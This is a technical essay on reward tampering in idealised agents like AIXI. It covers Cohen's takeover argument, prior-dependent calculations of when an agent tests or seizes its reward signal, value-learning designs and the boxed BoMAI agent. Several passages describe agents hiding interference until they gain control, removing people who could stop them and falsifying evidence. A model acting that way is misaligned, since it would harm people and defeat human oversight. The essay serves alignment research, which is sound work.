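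The agent could test whether its reward depends on the number in the world or on the signal it receives by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then follow the paper, which refutes the world hypothesis. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the signal. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. It would also keep spending energy to protect against ever more remote threats, such as a comet.

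The full argument has six assumptions, which Cohen explains in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The table restates them and adds whether AIXI satisfies each one.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Does AIXI satisfy it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It generates hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the origin of reward, at least as well as a human | Yes, because every universal prior includes all computable hypotheses |
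| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, by definition, relative to its prior |
| 3. It has no large bias towards the world hypothesis over the signal hypothesis | Depends on the prior |
| 4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses cost little | Depends on the environment, and on the dangers the prior attaches to experiments |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking over the world probably exists, and the agent is likely to find it | Depends on the environment and the prior |
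| 6. It can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game if winning is possible | Not under every prior, since a dogmatic AIXI can guess wrong on purpose |

The first four assumptions lead to the test and the attempt to control the signal. The last two lead to the catastrophe, in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and other resources to protect its reward.

The prior matters most directly for the third assumption, which denies a large bias against the signal hypothesis. Cohen does not expect this assumption to hold for every agent. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" would be far simpler than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it records a win", so the program would never use a move to test the second idea. But an agent that already has to model computers and cameras to do its job needs little extra to represent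 the hypothesis that the reward comes from the camera.

### How much prior weight a test needs

Write W for the world hypothesis and S for the signal hypothesis. After a history h in which nothing has interfered with the signal, Bayes' rule gives

w(S | h) ÷ w(W | h) = [w(S) ÷ w(W)] × [S(h) ÷ W(h)] = w(S) ÷ w(W).

The factor S(h) ÷ W(h) is 1 because both hypotheses assign the history the same probability. A million steps of honest work therefore do not change the prior odds. With the standard weights, these odds are 2^−(K(S) − K(W)). If the shortest program for S is ten bits longer than the one for W, W starts out 1,024 times as likely as S and stays that way. Changing the machine can alter each length by up to the invariance constant c, and therefore the difference by up to 2c.

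Whether the agent runs a test depends on these odds and on what the test costs. Suppose honest work is worth 0.7, a seized signal is worth 1, and a reversible test costs 0.01. Let p be the weight of S, with the rest on W. If S is true, the test shows the agent how to get the maximum reward from then on. If W is true, the agent goes back to work having lost 0.01. Testing is therefore worth

p × 0.99 + (1 − p) × 0.69 = 0.69 + 0.3p,

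which is more than 0.7 when p is above about 0.033. If the two programs have the same length, p is 0.5 and the agent runs the test. If the program for S is four bits longer, p is about 0.059 and the agent still runs it. At five bits, p is about 0.030, and the agent works honestly for as long as nothing else separates the hypotheses. Five bits is less than a single character of text.

An agent that looks further ahead will test at a lower value of p. Suppose the agent loses all its reward for one step when it tests, and weights the next n steps equally. Testing then increases its expected total reward if p is above 0.7/(0.3 × (n − 1)).

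| Steps the agent cares about | Weight of S above which it tests |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000023 |

This fits Cohen's explanation of the second assumption. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards, and thinks one hypothesis a billion times as likely as the other, has little reason to test them, but an agent that expects to act for a long time and finds both plausible should do so. Cohen also suggests short-sighted agents as a remedy for this reason. A bias of a few bits would not stop a far-sighted agent from testing, and a bias of about 30 bits, or a billion to one, would prevent the test only up to a horizon of roughly two billion steps.

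These figures assume that the agent can undo the test. Now add a third hypothesis with weight q, under which any test leads to hell. It also fits all the data from honest work. Testing is now worth

p × 0.99 + (1 − p − q) × 0.69,

and the agent refrains once q exceeds (0.3p − 0.01)/0.69.

| Weight of the signal hypothesis | Weight of hell that stops the test |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 |
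| 0.3 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.203 |

A longer horizon does much less to overcome this fear. Even if the test itself sacrificed no reward, the agent would refrain whenever q was more than 3/7 of p, because it would be risking 0.7 to gain 0.3. With p = 0.1, the threshold for q would rise only from 0.029 to 0.043.

AIXI could have such a fear even with an ordinary reference machine. If operators switch off any agent they catch tampering, and the agent values being switched off at 0, then something close to the hell hypothesis is true. Cohen agrees that people would shut down an agent if they noticed its interference, and infers that a capable agent would avoid doing anything noticeable until it could secure complete control. He also argues that a brilliant agent can usually devise a test that sacrifices little reward. That is plausible, but AIXI would also have to believe that the test was safe.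 If p = 0.1, AIXI won't run the test if it assigns even a 3% probability to somebody watching who would punish it.

An interviewer asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and marking the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the signal hypothesis would survive in an amended form: the reward is what the camera sees, except when the operators press the "invalid" button. This makes the hypothesis slightly more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether such moves could build up a bias large enough to stop the agent from considering it. Repeating the same exercise would not be enough for AIXI, because once the program for S contains the exception, further uses of the button need no extra bits.

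### Dogmatic priors for and against seizure

A prior can also determine whether AIXI seizes its reward by fixing AIXI's policy. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, AIXI follows any chosen computable policy π as long as V, the expected future reward of π under the ordinary universal mixture ξ, stays above the designer's threshold ε. Their theorem does not mention reward seizure, so applying it here is an inference.

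Let π first be a complete housework program that never interferes with the camera. With ε = 0.01, the household robot is about 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell. If its work earns a reward of 0.7 and it has learned to expect this, V stays far above ε, so the robot follows π and never touches the signal. The guarantee would lapse only if the robot came to expect almost nothing from its work, for instance because the owner stopped rewarding it.

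Now suppose π is the policy of seizing the signal at once, by covering the camera with a picture of the number 1 and then guarding the picture. Under the matching dogmatic prior, the robot starts doing this on its first step if the plan's value under ξ is above 0.01. A 2% chance of getting the maximum reward forever is enough. If the plan works, the reward is 1 at every step and V approaches 1, so the robot keeps guarding the picture. If the plan brings no reward, V eventually falls below ε, and the robot may try something else.

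The second robot seizes the signal because it gives honest work a 99% chance of leading to hell, even if honest work would bring more reward in an ordinary world. Suppose ξ values honest work at 0.7 and the seizure plan at only 0.02. The risk of hell lowers the value of honest work to about 0.007, so the robot still prefers seizure. "AIXI seizes its reward" and "AIXI leaves its reward alone" are each true under some purpose-built prior, so neither holds under every prior.

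The first of these priors is less useful as a safety measure than it sounds, because π specifies every action and the robot can therefore do housework no better than the program the designer wrote. The same arithmetic allows a looser version, in which the new environment copies ξ until the agent first takes a forbidden action and then sends it to hell. As long as the agent obeys, the weights of the two environments stay in the same proportion. Breaking the rule is worth less than ε, so AIXI obeys whenever some permitted policy is worth more than ε, and it can otherwise plan as well as its prior allows.

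The hard part is writing a program that recognises the forbidden actions from the agent's history and its next motor command. For example, a rule against covering the camera would still allow the agent to pay someone else to cover it.

### Is a prior that prevents seizure just mistaken?

A defender of the original argument could reply that seizure differs from the arbitrary behaviour that dogmatic priors produce. The inert robot stands idle when washing the dishes would bring it more reward, whereas a robot that successfully seizes its signal gets the most reward possible. If seizure really brings a reward of 1 and doing the assigned work brings 0.7, a prior that keeps AIXI from seizing the signal does so by giving it a false belief.

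Under every universal prior, AIXI seizes the reward signal whenever its current beliefs give seizure a higher value than every alternative. If seizure is possible and safe for the agent, an AIXI with accurate beliefs will choose it. The dogmatic prior against seizure therefore prevents seizure only while the agent stays ignorant. The prior for seizure also contains a false belief, that honest work leads to hell, but it makes the agent do what a well-informed AIXI would do anyway.

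How long a false belief lasts depends on its form. Suppose the wind blows a leaflet in front of the camera, and the reward changes to a number printed on it. If the robot was honest only because its prior favoured the world hypothesis by 30 bits, this one accident refutes that hypothesis and the bias no longer has any effect. A designer who relied on such a bias would have to prevent every accident of this kind. The fear of hell lasts longer, because the dogmatic environment gives the leaflet the same probability as ξ does. The robot learns that its reward follows the camera but still believes that touching the camera leads to hell, and it could find out otherwise only by breaking the rule.

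But AIXI cannot check which of its beliefs are false before it acts. If it has never tampered, everything it has seen fits both the hypothesis that tampering leads to hell and the hypothesis that tampering increases its reward. And if the operators reliably catch and punish tampering, the belief that tampering is disastrous is roughly true, and a well-informed AIXI would refrain as well. The unconditional claim that AIXI will seize its reward therefore needs two more premises, one about the world and one about the prior. AIXI's definition alone does not imply the claim, but the claim is more than an artefact of a badly chosen universal Turing machine, because an AIXI with accurate beliefs would seize its reward wherever it could get away with it.

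Another response is to stop maximising a reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard argues for agents whose utility depends on their model of the environment, so that they gain nothing by faking a percept. He accepts that such an agent needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. An agent with model-based utility is no longer AIXI, and its designers have to supply the utility function or let it learn one from reward, which the next section covers.

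### Critics of the 2022 assumptions

Some critics doubt that a trained system would pursue reward at all. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. On the critics' view, training resembles breeding dogs. A breeder keeps the dogs that do best at a task, but the dogs need not know about the selection or want to be selected. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without first learning a model of the world.

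This criticism applies to the step from AIXI to systems that people might build, not to AIXI itself, which maximises expected reward by definition. That definition does not settle whether an agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The robot whose dogmatic prior keeps it from touching the signal maximises expected reward, but it would not count as a reward optimizer because it turns down the chance to take reward without doing its task.

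Cohen answers the critics in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and again in the interview. His main example is an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what raises the score, test them in the first few rounds, and use what it learns in the rest. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that has learned to do this in games would at least consider doing it elsewhere. He also thinks the critics have misread his claim, which is only that an advanced agent will consider the signal hypothesis among others.

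The video-game example supports the first assumption well, because an agent that has to learn its goal during the task must treat some observations as evidence about that goal. But both hypotheses are compatible with treating the score as evidence of success, so the example gives no reason to favour the signal hypothesis over the world hypothesis. Cohen's argument still needs the third and fourth assumptions for that.

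When a critic says that a chess agent "just wants to win at chess", Cohen would say that the agent is convinced that reward comes only from winning. He regards the two statements as equivalent, but prefers his own because it makes clear that the agent needs an enormous bias towards one hypothesis. If so, the critics are predicting that the third assumption will fail for trained systems.

In his essay, Cohen estimates how likely that possibility is, and he describes his estimates as deliberately optimistic. Among very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid his argument, he gives a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35%, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AIXI without first choosing a reference machine, or at least a probability distribution over machines.

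Another objection in the interview is that natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Cohen replies that evolution optimises slowly and crudely and has not had time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks. Evolution can test a behaviour only when real people carry it out. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test behaviour in imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and can correct an agent that pursues a stand-in for reward.

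Imagined situations may well help to train an agent to exploit what its model already contains, but they can't replace the test with the piece of paper. When AIXI imagines holding the paper in front of the camera, W predicts that the reward will stay the same and S predicts that it will change. The odds between the two stay where the prior set them until the agent or something else actually covers the camera.

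## Learning values from reward when two priors must agree

Someone must write down the utility function for an agent whose utility depends on its model of the world, as Hibbard proposed. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) suggested an agent that is uncertain which utility function is the true one and learns about it from evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a concrete design in which the evidence is an ordinary reward signal. The agent has one prior over what will happen and another over what is valuable, and it may take only actions for which the two agree about the reward. Under this rule, the agent gains nothing by seizing its reward signal, whatever its prior over values. But the prior over values still determines which goal the agent pursues, and Everitt and Hutter left open whether two universal priors could agree closely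 enough for the rule to work.

### An agent with two priors

The agent takes one action and receives one reward. In Everitt and Hutter's running example, it plays chess.

1. The action a leads to a state s, which includes both the chessboard and the agent's sensors.
2. A judge who has the true utility function looks at the state and issues its utility as a reward, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
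3. The sensors report a reward r to the agent. An honest sensor reports what the judge issued. A jammed sensor might report 1 every time, like the delusion box.

The first prior, B, assigns probabilities to events and is the only prior an ordinary reward-maximiser needs. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensors report r in that state.

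The second prior, C, gives each utility function u a probability C(u) of being the true one. C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r. When the agent sees a reward r in state s, it discards every utility function with u(s) ≠ r and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This update treats the reported reward as if it came straight from the judge.

Everitt and Hutter assume that B(r | s) = C(r | s) in every state where the sensor is accurate. The two no longer match if the agent jams its sensor to always read 1. B then assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only the weight of the utility functions that value the state at 1.

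### Why learning values is not enough

Without the rule, the agent values an action by averaging over what it expects to believe afterwards:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over all states, rewards and utility functions.

Every utility function consistent with receiving reward r in state s has u(s) = r, so their average value at s is also r. V(a) therefore equals the expected reward, and the agent has the same incentive to take control of the reward signal as an ordinary reward-maximiser.

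In the chess example, the agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost game, and it can set its sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions, and the first is the true one.

| Utility function | Weight | Neutral position | Lost game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Win" | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| "Lose" | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses the game and jams its sensor at 1. The fake reward rules out "win", which leaves "lose" with a weight of 1, and under "lose" a lost game is worth 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the agent loses on purpose and falsifies the evidence that it should not have lost.

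The agent falsifies its evidence under any C that gives the easier goal positive weight, however small. If "lose" started with a weight of one in a billion, the fake reward would still raise it to 1. A universal prior over computable utility functions gives all of them positive weight. The incentive does depend on B, because the agent has to believe that jamming the sensor will work.

### The consistency rule

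Everitt and Hutter's rule allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. They prove that the value of an allowed action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states and utility functions.

The reported reward no longer appears, so the agent can't increase this value by changing the report alone. The proof is short:

1. In state s, the weight that the agent expects to give u after seeing the reward is Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r), summed over r.
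2. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise.
3. Since B(r | s) = C(r | s), these two terms cancel. That leaves C(u) times the sum of C(r | s, u) over r, which is 1 because u gives each state exactly one value.
4. The expected weight of u is therefore C(u), the same as before the action. Putting this into the first formula for V(a) gives the second.

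The agent can still learn, because the reward it sees may raise or lower the weight of u, but it cannot expect a shift in a particular direction. This is a version of conservation of expected ethics, a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would be tampering.

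The proof works for any C, so the theorem does not depend on the choice of prior as long as B and C agree in the honest states. The rule also requires the designer only to compare two probabilities, whereas the dogmatic prior against seizure requires a program that recognises forbidden actions, which is difficult to write.

Everitt and Hutter's agent judges outcomes by the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives, which removes one reason to stop its future self from learning. An agent that maximised the second formula directly, using its current weights, would have that reason over many steps, because its goal would change whenever it updated C.

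### The goal still depends on the prior

Under the rule, a lost game is worth the weight of "lose" minus the weight of "win". If "lose" has a weight of 1/3 and "win" has 2/3, a lost game is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0. If "lose" has a weight of 0.6 and "win" has 0.4, a lost game is worth +0.2, so the agent tries to lose. It has no reason to jam its sensor in either case.

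With weights of the form 2^−K(u), a one-bit difference in program length can determine which of these goals the agent pursues. If the program for "lose" is one bit shorter than the program for "win", the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and losing has a value of +1/3. A designer could also apply Leike and Hutter's blending method to C and put 99% of the weight on any computable utility function they like.

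Over several games, experience might correct a bad C. An agent that wrongly favoured "lose" would lose once, receive an honest reward of −1 and discard "lose". But if C wrongly favoured "win", the mistake could last, because an agent that looked only one step ahead would never lose a game and so never learn that the judge wanted it to lose. Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers a single step, and they list extending it to many steps as an open problem.

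The prior also affects which kinds of tampering the rule catches. Consider a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. With the original weights, B expects this sensor to report 1 after a loss with probability 2/3, while C gives a reward of 1 only probability 1/3, so the rule forbids the swap. If "win" and "lose" had equal weights, both probabilities would be 1/2 and the rule would allow it. The agent would gain nothing by swapping, but if it did so by accident, it would learn the opposite of the truth. (Everitt and Hutter describe the swap as allowed with the original weights too. By their own definition, it is allowed there only in the neutral position, but the values of 0 and −1/3 are still correct.)

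An appendix to the paper describes a more serious problem. C may include a utility function that values the reported reward itself. Like the signal hypothesis, this function fits every report, honest or not. If its weight is w, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the other utility functions don't depend on the sensors, an allowed action can gain at most 2w by tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that w may be small enough not to matter. But "value whatever the sensor reports" is plausibly a short program, and its weight depends on the reference machine.

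### A test with 20 states

Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a toy model. Its 20 states combined five situations with four sensor settings: accurate, sign reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go directly to any state.

An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The agent with the consistency rule first had to infer C from B. In an honest state, B's probability for each reward must equal the total weight of the utility functions that assign that reward. Each such state gives seven equations for ten unknown weights, and two well-chosen states were enough to recover C precisely. Under most settings, the rule then allowed only states with honest sensors. The rule usually excluded the reversed sensor because the prior gave the utility functions unequal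 weights, as in the chess calculation.

The experiment confirms the theorem in a favourable case. Everitt and Hutter knew that two particular states were honest, and they built B from a prior over the same ten utility functions. They did not test what happens when B and C disagree.

### Could two universal priors agree?

Everitt and Hutter ask whether B could be a Solomonoff-style prior over computable environments and C a similar prior over computable utility functions. They suggest that the two "may turn out to be sufficiently consistent", but do not know how much the priors can disagree before the theorem no longer holds.

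A simple bound answers part of this question. Suppose the rule allows B(r | s) and C(r | s) to differ by up to δ, summed over all rewards, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The expected reward under B is then within δ of the state's value under C. Distorting the report can therefore raise an allowed action's value at most δ above the state's value under C, so the incentive to tamper is small when δ is small.

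However, a change of reference machine can make the mismatch large. Suppose C still gives "win" odds of 2 to 1, but B now uses a machine that adds two bits in favour of worlds where the judge punishes losing, which raises B's odds for those worlds to 8 to 1. After an honest loss, B assigns probability 8/9 to a reward of −1, while C assigns it 2/3. The exact rule now forbids the agent from losing honestly. To allow it again, the designer would have to accept a total difference of 4/9.

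That tolerance is too loose, because two bits of disagreement are enough to bring the original problem back. Suppose the agent can also choose a faulty sensor that reports half of all losses as wins. After a loss, B expects −1 with probability 4/9 and 1 with probability 5/9, which also differs from C by a total of 4/9. The loosened rule therefore allows this sensor. With it, a lost game has an expected reward of 1/9, which is higher than the reward for the neutral position, so the agent loses on purpose.

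Using the same machine for both priors would not guarantee that they agree, because B depends on the length of whole environment programs, including the judge and the sensors, while C depends only on the length of utility functions. Everitt and Hutter describe a construction that guarantees agreement on any machine, in which the designer starts from C and builds B by specifying how the sensors alter the reward in each state. Changing the machine then changes both priors together, so the theorem still holds and only the goal may change. But Everitt and Hutter fear that this specification is too hard to write in most cases. A designer who had it could tell the agent to maximise the judge's original reward and would not need the consistency rule.

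### One way of learning under four priors

The agent's beliefs about its environment can also determine whether it learns values or chooses them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1.

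A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change what the agent expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers a fact that the environment already determines. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where every step carried a penalty of 0.1. The father stood nearer than the mother, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared each agent with a "counterfactual" agent that pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother. The agents that asked a parent all used the same rule for adopting the answer and differed only in their prior.

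| What the agent believes | Learning process | What it does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
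| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the third row, asking either parent has the same expected result, much as Everitt and Hutter's rule keeps expected beliefs fixed. The agent still does badly because it chooses which parent to ask based on convenience.

In a worse example, from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Each colour is equally likely to be the rewarded one whether or not the agent switches, so switching does not change the expected goal. The agent still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the state alone carries no information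 about the true utility function, whereas here the colour the agent plays reveals which goal it has.

One remedy is to fix the goal before the agent can affect it. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposes judging the future by the values people had at the start, because an agent rewarded for satisfying people would have a reason to make their values easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise the reward people will write there in an hour can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it has to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable under any prior over environments, although the agent's best guess about what people would have written still depends on the prior.

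### Telling goals from mistakes

Everitt and Hutter's agent can learn from reward because it assumes that the judge reports utility without error. They suggest extending the method to agents that learn by watching people or taking their advice. People make mistakes, so such an agent would have to work out both what a person wants and what mistakes the person makes in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot separate the two.

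They describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns the goals in R into a policy π, and it contains all the person's biases. Even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, many pairs explain it equally well:

- The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The person's only wish is to do what π prescribes, and the person does this perfectly.
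- The person wants to do anything except what π prescribes, and always picks the worst action.
- Given any pair that fits, the person has the opposite goals and an equally opposite way of pursuing them.

More observation cannot help, because all these pairs predict the same behaviour. Preferring simpler pairs does not help much either. A program for any of the first three pairs needs only a program for π and a few extra instructions. In every pair that fits, applying the planner to the goals produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The first three pairs are therefore within a small constant, c bits, of the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a pair also changes its length by at most c bits.

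This holds in any language with short programs for a few basic operations, such as negation and choosing the largest of several numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, and concede that their conclusion fails in contrived ones. For example, a language could encode a person's true goals and biases as the single character "0" and give every other pair an extremely long encoding. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its goals and follows π runs about as fast as π does.

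They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

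One could object that the reasonable pair may be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, if human brains pursue goals in a flawed way. The degenerate pairs would then contain it and be slightly longer. With weights of 2^−K, a difference of ten bits would favour the reasonable pair by about 1,000 to 1. The proved results allow this. An objector could add that scientists use simplicity to find good laws of nature, even though a list of everything that happens could replace those laws.

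The objection shows that "within c bits" is a weaker result than it sounds. But the objection gives a designer little reason to rely on simplicity, because another reasonable language could reverse a ten-bit difference. Physicists can test rival laws by experiment when the laws predict different results, but observing the person's behaviour would never correct a wrong choice of pair, since every pair predicts that behaviour equally well.

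Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that learn the intended reward function from user-provided data. These agents' inferences are highly sensitive to the prior and to the assumed link between what users want and what they do. The agents never observe the intended reward, so they cannot learn this link, and the designer has to specify it. Designers commonly assume that people act rationally apart from random slips, but this does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual approach avoids specifying the link, though an agent that uses it may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it in the imagined world.

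## A boxed agent whose safety proof needs a particular prior

The designs in the last section change what the agent learns to value. Another approach keeps an ordinary reward but isolates the agent, so that anything it does to the outside world comes too late to affect the reward it cares about. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such an agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). They prove that BoMAI eventually has no incentive to influence the outside world. The proof works for a prior that penalises memory use, but not for AIXI's usual prior.

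### The room and the mentor

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and in each episode it maximises only that episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step gives a reward of 0. BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world until it has received all of the current episode's reward.

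AIXI plans with a weighted average of all environments, whereas BoMAI plans each episode with the single most probable world-model. BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who takes over for a whole episode with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to 0 and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. These results hold for any prior with finite entropy that gives positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy, but the safety result depends on much stronger assumptions about the prior.

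### A reward that depends on next year

BoMAI has to learn how its world works and could learn the wrong model, so isolation alone is not enough. Cohen and colleagues compare a world-model in which the reward is the number the operator enters with one in which it is the number the computer's memory holds for that step a year later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both models predict every reward equally well, so the data never change the prior odds between them. The same was true of the world and signal hypotheses about reward seizure.

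BoMAI would plan differently under the two models. Under the second, it could gain by persuading the operator to leave the room and then start something that ends with a powerful ally editing the memory within the year. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode can influence. Only the first model is benign. BoMAI counts as unambitious when it plans with a benign model.

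BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, so the year-late model has no influence unless it ranks first. This requires less of the prior than averaging over models, as AIXI does. In such an average, the year-late model would keep some weight, and even a weight of one in a billion could decide between two actions that the most probable model rates equally.

### The memory penalty

The prior covers world-models that run on a Turing machine with two work tapes. During an episode, the machine reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can move only along a short tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited tape, but it cannot output anything.

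A model needs cells on the short tape to simulate the outside world during an episode. A benign model can run this simulation after the episode ends, because outside events cannot affect the room before then. The year-late model must simulate the coming year before it can output the current reward.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give each world-model a weight proportional to

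β^(ℓ + log₂ S) ÷ (S² × N),

where S is the number of internal states of its machine and N is the number of different machines with S states. The penalty parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and each extra cell multiplies the weight by β. If a model needs ten extra cells, it loses a factor of about 1,000 when β = 0.5 and a factor of 10^20 when β = 0.01.

The 2020 conference version made the weight proportional to β^ℓ but did not specify how the weight depended on the rest of the machine. Counting only tape cells would leave a gap, because a machine with enough internal states could store the outside world in them. The 2021 formula closes this gap by counting each doubling of the states as one more cell. The room, the main assumption and the theorem are otherwise the same in both versions.

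### How the proof works

By the theorem, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

1. Combine all the models that need more memory than the true environment μ into one weighted average, ρ. Because the data come from μ, the chance that ρ ever gives them c times the probability that μ does is at most 1/c.
2. If β is small enough, μ starts with more than c times the weight of ρ. With probability at least 1 − 1/c, no model that needs more memory than μ then ever comes first.
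3. The most probable model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour as accurately as one likes.
4. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than μ.
5. The most probable model is therefore eventually accurate and needs no more memory than μ, so it is benign.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
| --- | --- |
| The prior gives μ positive weight, which requires that some fixed number of cells is enough for every episode | Steps 2 and 3. Larger models have no rival that must keep up with them, and the most probable model may stay inaccurate |
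| β is small enough | Step 2. A larger model may start with too much weight for μ to overtake it |
| Accurate models that are not benign need more memory than μ (the Space Requirements Assumption) | Step 5. Such a model could be small enough to come first |

With the standard weights 2^−K, step 2 fails because program length does not measure memory use. The year-late model's program may be only a few bits longer than the true model's, and on some reference machines it may be shorter.

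A simplified calculation shows how small β may have to be. Suppose that, apart from the memory penalty, the prior gives the true environment's machine a weight of 2^−300 and all machines together a weight of 1. The larger models then have at most 2^300 × β/(1 − β) times the weight of μ. For a guarantee of 99%, this ratio must be below 1/100, so β must be below about 5 × 10^−93. If a different reference machine gave the true environment a weight of 2^−400, β would have to be about 10^30 times smaller. A designer who doesn't know how complex the world is on the chosen reference machine cannot tell whether a given β is small enough.

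A tiny β also slows learning. If two models are otherwise equally likely but one has an extra cell, then at β = 5 × 10^−93 the larger model ranks above the smaller only after it has assigned the data about 10^92 times as much probability.

### Christiano's criticism and the No Grue Assumption

The first draft penalised computing time instead of memory. Each model had a limit of ℓ computation steps per episode, and its weight was lower for larger ℓ and for higher Kolmogorov complexity of its machine's description. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that this prior did not penalise the time needed to compute the description.

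Suppose that simulating an episode with real physics takes 10^15 steps, and that β is below 0.999. The time penalty on the true model is then more than a trillion bits. A rival program could use the same physics to precompute every prediction for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions, and build the results into its machine as a lookup table. That machine would be fast, and its description would be longer by only a few bits plus the complexity of N. The true model would not overtake such rivals until BoMAI had run for more episodes than the largest number a trillion-bit program can print. The limit theorem could still hold, but no real agent would run long enough for it to matter.

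Cohen conceded the point. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues replaced Kolmogorov complexity with the number of machine states. The new formula is almost the same as the one from 2021, but it uses computing time in place of memory. A giant lookup table now needs a machine with a huge number of states, which the prior penalises directly.

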